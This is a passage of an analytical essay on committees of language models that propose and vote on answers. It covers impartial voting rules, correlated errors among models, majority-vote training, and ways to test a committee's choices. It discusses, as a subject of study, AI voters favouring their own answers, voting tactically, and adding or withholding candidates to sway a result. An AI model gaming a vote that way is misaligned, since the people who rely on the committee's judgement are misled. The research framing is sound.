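Plurality without self-votes fails this test. Suppose five models, A to E, each write a different answer. A votes for B's answer, B votes for C's, and so on, with E voting for A's. Each answer gets one vote, and the tie-break picks A's. If A had voted for C's answer instead, C's would have won with two votes, so A's ballot decided whether A's answer won.

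### Splitting the committee at random

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proposed a simple impartial rule. It assigns each member to one of two groups by coin toss. Only the first group votes, and the winner is the member of the second group with the most votes. No one's vote can help them win, because voters can't win.

Merged candidates need a small change. If A were a voter and B could win, A could vote for X and benefit. The committee should therefore toss one coin for each candidate and put all its authors on the same side. Suppose A, B and E prefer Y to Z, C prefers X to Z, and D prefers Y to X. The sleep study then has eight equally likely splits:

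| Candidates that can win | Models whose votes count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | D | Y |
| X and Z | C | X |
| Y and Z | A, B, E | Y |
| X | C, D | X |
| Y | A, B, D, E | Y |
| Z | A, B, C, E | Z |
| All three, or none (two splits) | None, or all | Random draw |

Y wins 46% of the time, X 33% and Z 21%. Making the vote impartial here means accepting a 21% chance of choosing Z, which even its own author ranked below Y.

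Researchers measure this loss by comparing the winner's votes, averaged over the coin tosses, with the votes of the most popular member. The random split guarantees the winner an average of at least a quarter of the most popular member's votes. Half the time, the most popular member is in the group that can win, and on average half of its supporters are in the group that votes. If only one member receives a vote, the guarantee is no better than a quarter.

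Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, showed that the random split's guarantee rises to 37.5% when the most popular member has two votes and to about 41% when that member has four. They also designed a rule that guarantees at least 50%. It considers the members one at a time in random order, so that more of the votes count.

No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected vote count is more than half the highest count, as an example with two members shows. Suppose C and D vote for each other. At least one of them, say D, has no more than a 50% chance of winning. If D withdraws its vote, impartiality requires D's chance to stay the same, so D still wins no more than half the time even though it received the only vote.

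The same example shows that no rule can give a useful guarantee without randomness. If a non-random rule picks C when the two vote for each other, it must still pick C after D withdraws its vote, even though C then has no votes. Alon and colleagues proved that every such rule can fail this way when the number of winners is fixed and smaller than the whole group.

These proofs assume that members can abstain. If everyone has to vote, Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees at least 7/12, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4. Holzman and Moulin proved that a fixed impartial rule must sometimes choose a member with no votes or reject a member that everyone else voted for.

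Groups that cooperate are even harder to guard against. Alon and colleagues showed that with ten members and one winner, no rule that is safe against cooperating pairs can guarantee more than a ninth of the highest vote count, while picking the winner at random guarantees a tenth. Keeping two models from the same developer on the same side of the split is therefore safer.

### Choosing more than one winner

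Much of the difficulty comes from having to name exactly one winner. In their survey of ways for peers to judge each other, Olckers and Walsh call a flexible number of prizes crucial to designing impartial rules.

A committee can use that flexibility by listing every candidate whose approval share reaches a fixed threshold. Whether a candidate is listed then depends only on the votes of models that didn't propose it. With a threshold of 70%, the sleep study's list contains X and Y. C could still keep X off the list by withholding its approval, which might draw more attention to Y, but it couldn't change whether Y is listed.

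The list is probably more useful than a winner to the researcher, who can fix two weaknesses as easily as one. It doesn't help someone who has to choose a single plan.

### Whether models vote tactically

The theory assumes that voters care about winning above all else. Nobody has shown that language models do when they vote on a catalogue. If they don't, the drawbacks of an impartial rule may outweigh its benefits.

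A benchmark published in June 2026 by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues offers a way to test part of this. It contains 600 small elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. A model gets a set of preferences and sees the other four ballots. In half the elections, it could get a better result by misreporting its preferences, and a program finds the ballots that would achieve this by checking every possible one. Different prompts ask the model to vote honestly, vote strategically, remember its civic duty or act as an expert.

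The paper doesn't include results for any language model. As a baseline, a random valid ballot improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant-runoff. A model would have to beat these figures to show any tactical skill. Even then, it would only have shown that skill when it knows everyone else's ballot, and a committee can prevent that by keeping votes private.

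*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) gives indirect evidence about whether models vote tactically. Four models debated and voted each other out over several rounds. In most debates, they eliminated Claude Opus 4 first and Grok-4 second, leaving o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matched the models' order on a public leaderboard, with the lowest-ranked eliminated first. Tactical voters would have tried to remove their strongest rivals early, so the models seem to have voted mostly on quality, although the experiment wasn't designed to test for tactics.

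Margalit and colleagues suggest that impartial rules will matter more if developers start training or prompting models to do well on leaderboards where the models judge each other.

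## What goes wrong when the voters also write the options

Removing self-votes makes it harder for a model to help its own answer, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share. Voting can only rank the answers that were proposed. In the sleep study, all five models missed that one month is too short to show a lasting benefit, so no voting rule can recover that point.

The same gap can also lead the models to approve a bad answer. Suppose the researcher asks them how to stop volunteers from dropping out, and one model proposes cutting the study to two weeks. That would be too short to show whether the benefits last, but models that don't take this into account may vote for the proposal because fewer people would drop out.

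*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows both effects on multiple-choice questions. The researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This judge passed wrong answers that matched its own, and failed right answers to questions it had got wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Unlike these judges, a voter in a committee can switch answers after reading the catalogue, as model D did when it dropped its own proposal in favour of Y. The harm from a shared gap depends largely on whether the voters recognise a good answer they didn't come up with.

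### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how often a group reaches the right verdict. If an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options, and each independently has the same chance $p$ of picking the right one, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

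Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right. If five voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such voters, that rises to about 98%. As long as $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, it falls toward zero. For voters who are each right 45% of the time, it is 41% with five voters and about 16% with 101.

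Independence here means that A being wrong on a question doesn't change the probability that B is wrong too. The theorem also assumes that each voter backs the option it believes is right, and that the right option is on the ballot. A closed committee can't guarantee that the right option is there, because the voters wrote the ballot. If it is missing, $p$ is zero for every voter.

Independence fails whenever some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose five voters are each right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, while the majority is right on 94% of the easier questions and 32% of the harder ones, or 63% overall. With 101 voters, the majority gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy falls to 51%, below a single voter's 60%.

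### The effective number of voters

One way to express this loss is to ask how many independent voters would give as much information as the actual ones. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

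$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

For $m$ independent voters, the variance is just $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Six voters with a correlation of $r = 0.6$ count as $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.6) = 1.5$ independent voters. A hundred count as 1.66, and adding more can never raise the total above $1/r$, or about 1.67.

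The formula measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not whether the vote favors the correct answer. In the example with easier and harder questions, the correlation is only about 0.17, so 101 voters are equivalent to 5.7 independent ones. That many independent voters would be right about 70% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 51% of the time. The effective number is therefore useful for spotting votes that add little, but it's a poor guide to a committee's accuracy.

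### Measurements of shared errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, using 1,000 questions from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two AI answers. The answer key for the first three tests was the majority opinion of 100 people.

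| Test | Average error correlation | Effective voters | Majority vote | Best single model | Predicted for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. The best single model beat the majority vote on three tests and practically tied with it on MNLI, but identifying that model required an answer key. Even unanimous answers on MNLI were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

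Using models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six independent voters on the first three tests. That comparison favours people because their majority opinion supplied the answer key, so a mistake made by most people was marked correct. Some of the models' shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent voters on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

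*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that models often make the same mistakes. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since test writers often include wrong answers meant to be tempting.

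*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent models. The paper cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

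### Similar answers to open-ended questions

On open-ended questions, it is easier to measure whether models give similar answers than whether they make the same mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 real open-ended requests and compared the replies' embeddings. The average similarity between two models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while replies paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of replies used a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real variety.

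Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Without human answers to the same requests, it's hard to know how unusual the rest is.

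Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images in a few replies each. Most of these rare images appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors, which is a reason to ask proposers for lists, as CHOIR does.

This pattern suggests that a catalogue will often contain one candidate that many models proposed and several that came from only one model each. The popular candidate may be better, but it also starts the vote with an advantage because more of the voting models proposed it.

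AI judgements of open-ended work may also be too similar. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It reports that the AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different papers.

### Weighting votes to allow for shared errors

If some votes mostly repeat others, a program could count them for less. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed two methods that use information about the voters. The first, Optimal Weight, gives a model's vote a weight based on its accuracy $x$ and the number of options $K$:

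$$w = \ln \frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The stronger model can therefore outvote five of the weaker ones. Without an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree across many questions.

The second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, also uses these agreement rates. For each option, it calculates the number of votes expected if each model's peers had given different answers from the ones they gave. It then picks the option whose actual votes exceed this number by the most.

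With four strong models, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on comparisons of AI answers, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. On the MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8% with the estimated weights, but only to 18.7% with the second method.

Weighting the votes helps, but it leaves most shared errors in place. In Kohli's tests, two standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent voters. Ai and colleagues' main theorems assume that, for any given correct answer, the models err independently, although an appendix relaxes this assumption. If two models agree because they make the same mistake, estimating their accuracy from their agreement will overrate both.

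Both methods need many questions with a fixed number of options, and Ai and colleagues leave open-ended questions for future work. A committee that votes on one catalogue has almost no data to estimate the weights from.

### Ideas that only one model has

A good idea can also get lost after a model has proposed it. Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, a June post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, tested this on 16 open-ended prompts, half about strategy and half for writing tasks. Three models answered each prompt alone. Krishnan then produced a final answer in three ways:

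- Another model blended the three answers into one.
- A version of Karpathy's LLM Council produced one after peer review.
- A selector picked one of the answers and left it unchanged.

An AI model broke the answers into separate ideas, and Krishnan grouped the ideas that meant the same thing. Two judges rated these ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether they had survived.

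Blending kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had. The council kept 24% of them, and about a third of the good ideas that several models shared. One lost idea was to recover damaged customer data by asking people to confirm doubtful details, such as their address, the next time they logged in.

These losses may be less serious than they sound. If the final answer is as long as one of the three originals, it has room for only about a third of their ideas, so 24% isn't far below what length alone would produce. Oddly, the selector kept 37% of the good single-model ideas but only 24% of the shared ones, although an idea in two answers should survive a random pick twice as often as an idea in one. Krishnan notes that there were few good shared ideas, so the apparent advantage of shared ideas in the council needs testing on more prompts.

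Blending and the council both produced new text, so only the selector resembles a vote. A catalogue shows every candidate to every voter, so a rare idea can't disappear in a summary. The idea still needs votes from models that didn't think of it, which may be hard to get. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, most of the right answers that the committee rejected had come from a single model.

### The Language Model Council

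A closed committee can also write the questions. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models ranked one another on emotional intelligence. The questions began as short scenarios written by people, such as one about a girl whose bullied brother has begged her not to tell their parents. Each model expanded five scenarios into detailed dilemmas, making 100 in total. Every model then answered every dilemma and judged the answers by comparing each with one from the same reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B.

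Twelve of the 20 models showed self-preference, rating themselves higher than the council as a whole did, but leaving out their judgements of themselves hardly changed the ranking. Zhao and colleagues also had 102 people judge answers by nine of the models. The council's ranking matched the human ranking better than any single AI judge's did.

This human check covers the judging but not the choice of questions, because the human judges read dilemmas the council wrote. If no model wrote about a certain kind of conflict, the judges wouldn't see it. The human-written scenarios limit this problem because they set the subject of each dilemma before any model started writing. A committee could do something similar by giving its proposers a checklist of common problems in studies.

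The choice of reference model may have affected the ranking more than self-preference did. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it was 20th on a well-known public leaderboard that GPT-4o led. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had an advantage because the judges compared all its answers with those of a smaller model from the same family. Removing self-votes can't correct for this, because all the judges made the same comparison.

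How well a model did on the dilemmas was only weakly related to how well it judged, which is another reason to choose proposers and voters separately.

### Adding an option to change the winner

Proposing a candidate can change the result even if that candidate has no chance of winning. In the earlier Borda count of the sleep-study candidates, Y beat X by seven points to six because C and D ranked Z above X. No model ranked Z first, but if D had not proposed it, X would have beaten D's favourite, Y, by three points to two.

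Economists call it strategic candidacy when someone enters or withdraws an option to get a better result. A model can also benefit from withholding a good answer. In the earlier vote on changes to the plan, P (recruit forty volunteers) would beat Q (split the twenty volunteers into two groups) by three votes to two if those were the only candidates. Adding R (recruit ten more people as a control group) moves model E's vote from P to R, which leaves P and Q tied. E ranks R first, P second and Q third, so under plurality voting it would do better not to propose R, even though every other model ranks R second.

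Merging duplicates doesn't solve this problem, because Z and R make separate points. Collecting proposals independently makes the problem hard to exploit, since D couldn't have known that proposing Z would help Y. The risk is greater if models can add candidates after seeing the others, as in Tian and colleagues' procedure, where a model could write a new answer at any step.

With pairwise counting, if one candidate beats every other in a direct comparison, adding another candidate that also loses to it can't change the winner. With full rankings, the committee can also remove each losing candidate in turn and recount the ballots without collecting new votes. If the winner changes, the result depends on which losing candidates were on the list.

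### Training on the winners

A wrong winner does more lasting harm if it is used to train a model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which makes it more likely to give similar ones. When there is no answer key, developers can use self-consistency instead, treating the model's repeated attempts as votes and rewarding those that match the most common answer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways the vote can be wrong. A small sample may, by chance, produce a different winner from the answer the model would give most often in the long run. More attempts make this less likely. The model's most frequent answer may also be wrong, and then more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win, just as adding voters in Condorcet's theorem makes the majority less likely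 to be right when each voter is right less than half the time.

Training then makes the mistake more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a wrong answer increases its share of the next vote, making it more likely to be rewarded again. In its tests, wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions.

Narrow winners can have an outsized effect. GRPO, a common training method, scales each attempt's reward by comparing it with the rest of its group. If a fraction $f$ of the attempts match the winning answer, each of those attempts gets a scaled reward of

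$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

An attempt gets a score of 1 if it matches an answer given half the time, but 3 if it matches an answer given only 10% of the time. Training therefore pushes hardest towards an answer when it has the least support in the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving positive reward only when the winner has a large share of the votes and a clear lead.

Training on majority votes often works anyway. Wang and colleagues tested it with five small models on six sets of questions. The basic method improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in four. In the other three, training collapsed before the end. Results varied with the questions even for the same model, as when Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on one set of maths problems but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on another.

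Wang and colleagues' method learns more cautiously from divided votes, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 combinations. But it can't identify a wrong answer that wins decisively, because it treats decisive votes as reliable.

These experiments used a single model and questions with short, checkable answers. A committee of different models might share fewer mistakes at first. If all its members then trained on the winning answers, they would probably become more alike, making their later votes less independent.

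### Outside help

An outside proposer can supply good answers to questions where the voters proposed none, but this helps only if the voters recognise those answers as good. Suppose the candidates include a good answer to 70 of 100 questions, and the voters pick it 80% of the time, for 56 successes. An outside proposer then adds good answers to another 20 questions. If the voters had merely failed to think of these answers, they might pick them 80% of the time too, which would raise the total to 72. If they lack the knowledge to judge them and pick them only 30% of the time, the total is 62.

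The outsider should have different information from the committee. For the sleep study, it could be a sleep researcher or a search through published criticisms of similar trials. Another general-purpose model would be cheaper but more likely to repeat what the committee had already written. A new prompt would be cheaper still. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made replies more varied, but more varied replies may still omit the missing answer.

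Using outside voters stops models from voting for their own answers, but the outsiders may make the same mistakes as the committee. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters on MNLI fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among the nine models would raise the effective number of voters to about 3.5. Finding voters that reach their judgements differently is probably the way to lower that correlation.

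A tool can be such a voter. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses one to check answers and gives the verified ones more weight in the vote. In the sleep study, a program could calculate how likely a trial with twenty people is to detect a given improvement in sleep, which would test X directly. The program would not help decide how long the study should be, because that depends on what the researcher wants to know.

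A "none of these" option works when the voters can tell that the list is poor. The rule in *What If Consensus Lies?* similarly withholds rewards from unclear winners. But if all the models have overlooked the same point, they may see no reason to reject the list. Asking "What is the most important point missing from this list?" may work better. A model that has already seen X, Y and Z doesn't need to repeat them, so it may mention the study's length. This adds a round of proposals after the models have seen the list, so the committee should use a voting rule that limits strategic candidacy, such as pairwise counting.

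Human review is most useful before the vote. A person who sees only the winner will probably check whether it is correct, and X would pass because twenty people is a small sample. Someone who reads the whole catalogue can ask what is missing. People may also value things that AI voters overlook. In HybridQuestion, most of the professors supported the question on evaluation standards, but an all-AI vote would have shown no support for it.

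Reading the catalogue first could narrow the reviewer's thinking too, so it is safer for the reviewer to list a few weaknesses before seeing the models' proposals, then add them to the catalogue anonymously. The models can vote on these entries like any others. If they reject one that the reviewer considers serious, the reviewer can ask them why before accepting the result. Planted candidates with known flaws can test whether the voters also accept answers they should reject.

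## Testing the result without an answer key, and comparing it with other methods

The sleep-study committee voted three to two for X (the sample is too small) over Y (there is no control group), and the researcher has no answer key to check the choice against. Researchers can still test a committee, but each test supports only a limited conclusion.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
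|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the candidates without seeing the votes | The winner matches expert opinion | Whether the experts are right |
| Wait for later outcomes | The chosen answer worked in practice | Whether a rejected answer would have worked better |
| Ask similar questions with a hidden answer key | The committee can find answers of this kind | How it does when experts disagree |
| Plant good and bad candidates | The voters notice the merits and faults in the planted candidates | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
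| Vote again with the list shuffled | The result isn't due to order or chance | Whether a stable result is correct |
| Remove one model at a time | No single model decided the result | Mistakes that all the models share |

### Blind ratings by experts

The researcher could show X, Y and Z to several sleep scientists, in random order and without the votes, and ask which weakness is the most serious. Over many questions, the researcher could also check whether the experts prefer the committee's winner to the answer the best single model gave on its own. If they don't, the other four models aren't worth running.

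This test only works if the experts agree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) ran into this problem when testing whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

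Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, as a researcher's preferences afterwards matched those of the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement improved only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. It was 83% for confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the scores, but there were fewer than twenty such comparisons.

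The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Sleep scientists could disagree about X and Y for similar reasons. For example, someone who expects the app to have a large effect will worry less about having only twenty volunteers.

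For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently judged to be at least two points apart. Anthropic explains in its summary that the team looked for cases where people agree, because disagreement makes the right answer unclear. Other researchers' scores matched these judgments an estimated 77% of the time. Because the test leaves out close calls, that figure is little help in estimating how often experts would agree on a choice like X or Y.

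### How well AI models judged the proposals

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs. None of the others was clearly better than guessing. If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%, but the true range is probably wider because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Fable 5's score also depended on how long it reasoned, and fell to 48% at its lowest effort setting.

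Baig and colleagues found two biases that lowered the models' accuracy. Reversing the order of a pair changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that shifted most tended to score worst, even though the scores averaged both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

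Adding examples of the researchers' earlier judgements to the instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% and Kimi K3's from 59% to 66%, but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The comparison may be unfair to both the researchers and the models. One reader calculated in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had reasoned briefly and without web search. The models also had no discussion stage. Opus 4.6 had filtered the proposals for quality before any person saw them. If AI judges have similar tastes, that filter removed many of the differences they would have noticed and kept those they tend to miss. The models might do better at rejecting the worst entries in an unfiltered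 catalogue.

### What weak voters add

If a voter picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time, as Fable 5 does, its vote multiplies the odds that its chosen candidate is better by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. For a researcher, who picks the better one 77% of the time, the factor is about 3.3. Three independent votes for the same candidate from models as good as Fable 5 therefore count about as much as one vote from a researcher.

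Suppose all five sleep-study voters were this good and made independent mistakes. If X beat Y by three votes to two, two votes on each side would cancel out. The remaining vote would give X a 60% chance of being the better answer, the same as if only one model had voted.

Voters who guess make the result worse. If a 60% voter shares a committee with four models that choose at random, the majority is right with probability

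$$0.6 \times \tfrac{11}{16} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{5}{16} \approx 0.54$$

The fractions are the chances that at least two, or at least three, of the four guessers guess right. The researcher would do better to ask only the 60% voter. On tasks like those in *TASTE*, a committee should therefore let any model propose answers, but let a model vote only after it has shown that it can beat chance.

### Waiting for the outcome

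A later outcome can replace an expert's opinion. *TastyBench* (2025) asks models to predict which research approaches will prove useful. It measures usefulness by how quickly a paper collects citations, ranking papers by the slope of a straight line fitted to their number of citations over time. This measure rewards fashionable topics as well as good ideas.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results instead. A model designs experiments for one of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed less than half as much as the expert. The estimated advantage was a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its size is quite uncertain.

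*TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In *TasteVal*, a model can drop a bad idea after seeing the first results, whereas in *TASTE* it has to predict what experts will prefer before anyone has tried anything. The *TASTE* task is closer to voting on a catalogue. A committee that can run a small pilot of its two leading candidates might therefore learn more from that than from another vote.

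For the sleep study, the researcher could add more volunteers and see whether the result becomes clearer. But that wouldn't show whether adding a control group would have helped more. To find that out, the researcher would have to run both versions of the study.

### Hidden keys and planted candidates

The researcher can also give the committee past study plans whose main weakness later became clear, for example because a larger trial contradicted the results, without revealing that weakness. The plans should be obscure or recent, since a famous failure may be described in a model's training data. Sherburn keeps the *TasteVal* tasks private for the same reason.

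With a hidden key, the researcher can see whether the committee failed because the proposers left the right weakness out of the catalogue or because the voters didn't choose it. Someone still has to decide whether a free-text candidate matches the key. If an AI model does this, it needs checking too. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a statistical framework for assessing such graders during the experiment.

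Planting candidates known to be good or bad tests the voters on the actual question. For the sleep study, a good candidate would be "One month is too short to show whether any benefit lasts", which all five models missed. A bad one might be "The study tests only one app, so it can't show whether that app works", which sounds like a criticism but is wrong. The editor should match both to the other entries in length and style so voters can't spot them by their wording.

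A planted candidate has no author on the committee, so it can't receive self-votes. The researcher should therefore judge it by its share of approvals from models that wrote none of the candidates, or count only the votes each candidate received from models that didn't write it. Planted candidates can also take votes from real ones. If the models rank the list, the researcher can delete the plants and recount, but if each model names only one favourite, the committee needs a separate vote without the plants.

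One or two plants prove little. If the voters reject all of $m$ independent bad candidates, the highest acceptance rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

This is 26% for ten plants and about 10% for thirty. The plants should also vary, since thirty versions of the same error only test whether the voters detect that error.

### Repeating the vote and removing models

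The vote is easy to rerun because the catalogue already exists. The researcher can shuffle the catalogue, start new conversations and collect the ballots again, perhaps ten times. Some reruns should keep the original order. If the winner changes as often in these as in the shuffled reruns, the cause is random variation in the models' answers, not the order.

These reruns test only the vote. Starting again from the proposals also shows how much the result depends on which candidates the models happened to propose and how the editor merged them. X might win all ten votes on one catalogue, then lose on the next because a model has proposed the length of the study as a candidate.

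A researcher can remove one model at a time without making new calls by dropping only its ballot. In the sleep-study vote, removing any one of A, B or E leaves a two-to-two tie, and removing either C or D leaves X ahead three to one. X never loses, but its win in the full vote depends on each of the votes from A, B and E.

Dropping a model's proposals as well as its votes can have a larger effect. Three models proposed X, so it stays on the list if any one of them is dropped. Only C proposed Y, so dropping C removes Y, and D then has to vote for something else. One of the tests should also drop all models from the same developer together, since removing just one may change nothing if the others vote the same way.

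### Four other ways to choose an answer

The same tests can compare propose-then-vote with simpler methods. All four of the methods below start with the same five answers.

**Universal self-consistency** gives all the answers to one model and asks it to return the number of the one most consistent with the rest. The model judges which answers agree, whereas ordinary self-consistency relies on exact matching. In the sleep study, the model would probably pick A's, B's or E's answer, since all three make the same point.

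**Semantic voting** needs no model to read the answers. Jiang and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding and score answer $a_j$ by its similarity to the others:

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(a_j, a_k)$$

Suppose the similarities are 0.90 between A and B, 0.86 between A and E, 0.84 between B and E, 0.40 between C and D, and 0.30 for every other pair. A then scores $(0.90 + 0.86 + 0.30 + 0.30)/5 = 0.47$, narrowly ahead of B and E, while C and D score 0.26. A's wording wins because it is closest to the middle of the largest group. Jiang and colleagues also discard everything outside the largest group before scoring, so that odd answers can't distort the result. Here that step would delete Y and Z.

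**A blended answer** comes from one model that reads all five answers and writes a new one. The new answer could mention the small sample, the missing control group and the self-reporting together.

**A separate judge**, which may be a general model or a reward model, scores or compares the answers and returns the best. Unlike universal self-consistency, it selects for quality rather than agreement, so it can pick C's answer even though no other model gave it.

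In universal self-consistency and semantic voting, the proposers don't vote on each other's answers, so both methods would miss D's switch from Z to Y. You can easily check whether this matters by recording, over many questions, how often models vote for something other than their own proposal. If they rarely do, one of these cheaper methods will usually give the same winner.

### Selection and blending compared

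Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, compared selection with blending, using four model calls for each. One model wrote three answers, then used the fourth call either to pick one of them or to write a new answer with all three in view. The blending prompt for code contained the problem, the "reference solutions", and instructions to review them and write a function, with no instruction to identify the best solution.

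The table shows part of the results. MATH contains competition math problems, and MBPP contains basic programming tasks. The AlpacaEval figures are the share of open-ended requests on which GPT-4 preferred the tested answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. The last column gives the score for always picking the best of the sampled answers.

| Model and test | One answer | Selection | Blending | Perfect selection |
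|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 27.6 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 29.3 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 55.2 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, AlpacaEval | 48.0 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, MATH | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, MBPP | 73.2 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 78.6 |

In eight tests with each of these two models, blending beat selection 15 times out of 16 and tied once. Li and colleagues think this is because training teaches models to write but gives them little practice in judging. Both models are old, and later ones have had more training as judges, so the gap may have narrowed. The last column also shows that a perfect selector would have beaten blending every time, so the candidates included better answers that the models failed to recognise.

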